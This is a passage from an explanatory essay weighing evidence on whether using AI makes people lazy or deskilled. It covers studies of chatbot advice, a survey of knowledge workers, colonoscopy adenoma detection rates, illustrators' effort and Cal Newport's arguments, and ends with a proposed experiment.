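The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were both paid for correct answers and given feedback. That counts against the idea that they had no reason to care. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues that used questions about films, money also made little difference to how often people accepted a chatbot's bad advice.

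The result most relevant to the debate about laziness is that people who enjoyed thinking less, according to a questionnaire, were more likely to go along with the wrong answers. Psychologists regard this enjoyment as a fairly stable trait, and the experiment lasted only minutes, so the assistant can't have caused the differences in it. The same trait may explain some of the lazy use of AI that people notice. AI gives people who already dislike thinking hard an easier way to avoid it, and makes their avoidance more visible.

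### What knowledge workers report

Davenport could find support in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey by Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues. They asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe real tasks they had done with it, and collected 936 examples. For each example, people compared the effort that various kinds of thinking had taken with the effort they would have taken without AI.

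Participants reported less effort in most cases. The share ranged from 55 percent for evaluation, such as judging the quality of an answer, to 79 percent for understanding information. People with more confidence in the AI for a task also reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

The survey's main weakness is that it relies entirely on self-reports. Few respondents had done the same task with and without AI, so most had to imagine the comparison. In the 2026 experiment on the "speedup illusion", people reported less effort with AI but took just as long, which suggests caution about such judgments.

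The survey also cannot show that trusting AI causes people to think less, because the type of task could explain both. A person who asks a chatbot to reformat a list of addresses will trust it more, and think less, than a person who asks it to assess a contract. Liu and colleagues raise a similar objection when they class the survey as correlational evidence.

Even if the reports are accurate, they aren't enough to show that workers have become lazier. Most people want a tool to save them effort, and we would need to know what workers did with the effort they saved. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found that some of it shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from doing a task to supervising it. This fits Kellerman's description of employees worn out by supervising AI at least as well as it fits Davenport's.

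### Doctors without the AI

The evidence on experienced professionals is more worrying, though it concerns skill rather than effort. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how colonoscopies performed without AI changed after doctors had begun using it in others.

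They studied four clinics in Poland that introduced the tool at the end of 2021. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they examined 648 patients without AI and found at least one in 145, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

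If AI caused all of the drop, then in one of every 17 patients they examined without it, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so this would be deskilling in the strict sense, the loss of a skill they already had.

The study's main weakness is that doctors weren't randomly assigned to start using AI. The researchers compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The clinics were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total, up from 795 in the first. Doctors who work faster or are more tired may miss more, with or without AI.

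The AI-assisted examinations in the second period strengthen this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of those patients, a lower share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. AI tools generally help doctors find more adenomas, so heavier workloads or a healthier set of patients may explain part of the fall. The doctors' own searching may also have got worse, with the tool only partly making up for it.

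Even if AI caused the whole drop, "lazy" would be a strange word for it. A doctor who expects the AI to draw a box around anything suspicious may search the screen less actively without noticing or deciding to try less hard. They still have a strong reason to find a growth that could kill the patient. Shaw's explanation fits better than Davenport's here, because attention could weaken through habit in someone who cares as much as ever.

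Younger doctors may face a different problem. Liu and colleagues point to a 2026 article by Yuhe Ke and colleagues on "never-skilling" in medical education. A trainee who always has the marks on the screen may never learn to search properly. A before-and-after comparison of experts can't detect this, because a trainee has no earlier performance to compare with.

### When doing less makes sense

An experiment with professional illustrators shows how people can put less effort into their work without caring less about it. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that AI sped up the first stage of the work but greatly reduced how much further effort improved the result. A significant number of the illustrators accepted lower final quality to save time.

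Suppose, for example, an illustrator will spend another hour on a picture only if it raises the quality by at least 10 points.

| Hours of work | Quality without AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 78 |
| 4 | 85 | 80 |

Without AI, the second, third and fourth hours add 20, 15 and 10 points, so the illustrator works for four hours and reaches 85. With AI, the second hour would add only 5 points, so they stop after one hour at 70. The picture is worse and they have worked a quarter as long, but their standard for what makes an hour worthwhile hasn't changed. If the AI disappeared, they would go back to working for four hours.

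Chen and colleagues describe the result as weakening the motivation that creative excellence requires. That is fair if motivation means the reward for continuing, which fell, but it would be misleading if readers concluded that the illustrators no longer cared about quality. An employer could change the outcome by paying more for excellent pictures, which would be much harder if the problem were the illustrators' character.

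Such choices may still be bad for everyone else. If thousands of illustrators each stop at 70, clients will see fewer pictures that reach 85. An illustrator who never works a fourth hour might also eventually lose the skill to improve a picture in that time.

### The case for keeping difficult work

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and concentration, argues that people should protect difficult thinking whether or not AI changes their character. In an earlier essay, *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, he describes interviewing university students about how they wrote with ChatGPT. They mostly held long conversations with it about their essays rather than having it write for them. These conversations often seemed to take more time than just writing.

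Newport concluded that the students wanted to reduce the maximum strain of writing more than the total effort. Writing unaided requires short periods of intense concentration, and talking to a chatbot made those periods less demanding. If that is right, it isn't enough to ask whether AI users work less. A student could spend three easy hours on an essay instead of two hard ones, working longer but avoiding the part that teaches the most.

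Newport sees nothing wrong with avoiding the strain of writing in work emails and routine reports, where the writing only passes on information. But in education, the strain is often part of learning. He compares students who avoid it to recruits who ride electric scooters on marches at a military training camp. The recruits would arrive sooner, but the marches are meant to make them fit.

The comparison is good, but a lot of work also trains the person doing it. A junior lawyer's summary of a case helps a senior colleague, who only needs it to be correct, but writing it also teaches the junior lawyer to read cases. If the firm judges only the summary, AI is an obvious improvement, and the firm may not notice the lost training until it needs a new senior lawyer.

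In the October essay, Newport uses Liu and colleagues' experiments to make a stronger claim, arguing that smartphones took years to show their effects, whereas with chatbots "hard thinking quickly becomes intolerable". The participants attempted at least four-fifths of the test problems after losing the chatbot, which doesn't support the claim that hard thinking had become intolerable. An effect can also appear quickly without being powerful or lasting.

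Newport accepts that nobody knows whether the effects are permanent, and suggests that the same people might do much better later, in a setting where AI was clearly not an option. If so, the harm from using a chatbot depends partly on expecting to have one, and a school could reduce it by making some lessons predictably free of AI. Difficult work matters either way, because people who leave all their thinking to AI will lack practice even if they are still willing to think.

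### What would count as evidence of laziness

These studies measured what people did on particular tasks, how well they performed, or what they reported about the tasks. Davenport's claim is about a general preference, so testing it would take a different kind of study.

Psychologists can measure how much people dislike effort by offering them choices. Suppose a person can do an easy memory task for $1 or a harder one for more. If they choose the harder task only when it pays at least $1.50, they require 50 cents for the extra effort. Researchers could measure this amount for many people, randomly give half of them an AI assistant to use at work for six months, and then measure everyone again without the assistant.

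If the price rose to $1 among people who had used the assistant and stayed the same among the others, AI would have made effort less attractive to its users. The memory task should have nothing to do with their jobs, so that lost practice couldn't explain the change. Researchers could add a physical task, such as squeezing a handgrip. A higher price for every kind of effort would support Davenport's view, while a higher price only for writing reports would support Shaw's explanation based on habits or Kellerman's based on over-reliance on AI for specific tasks.

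The difficulty would be finding a control group. Few office workers would agree to avoid chatbots for six months, and those who did might enjoy effort more than their colleagues do. A company that is introducing an AI tool in stages could decide at random which offices get it first. The offices still waiting would provide a fair comparison, as long as their employees didn't use chatbots on their phones in the meantime.
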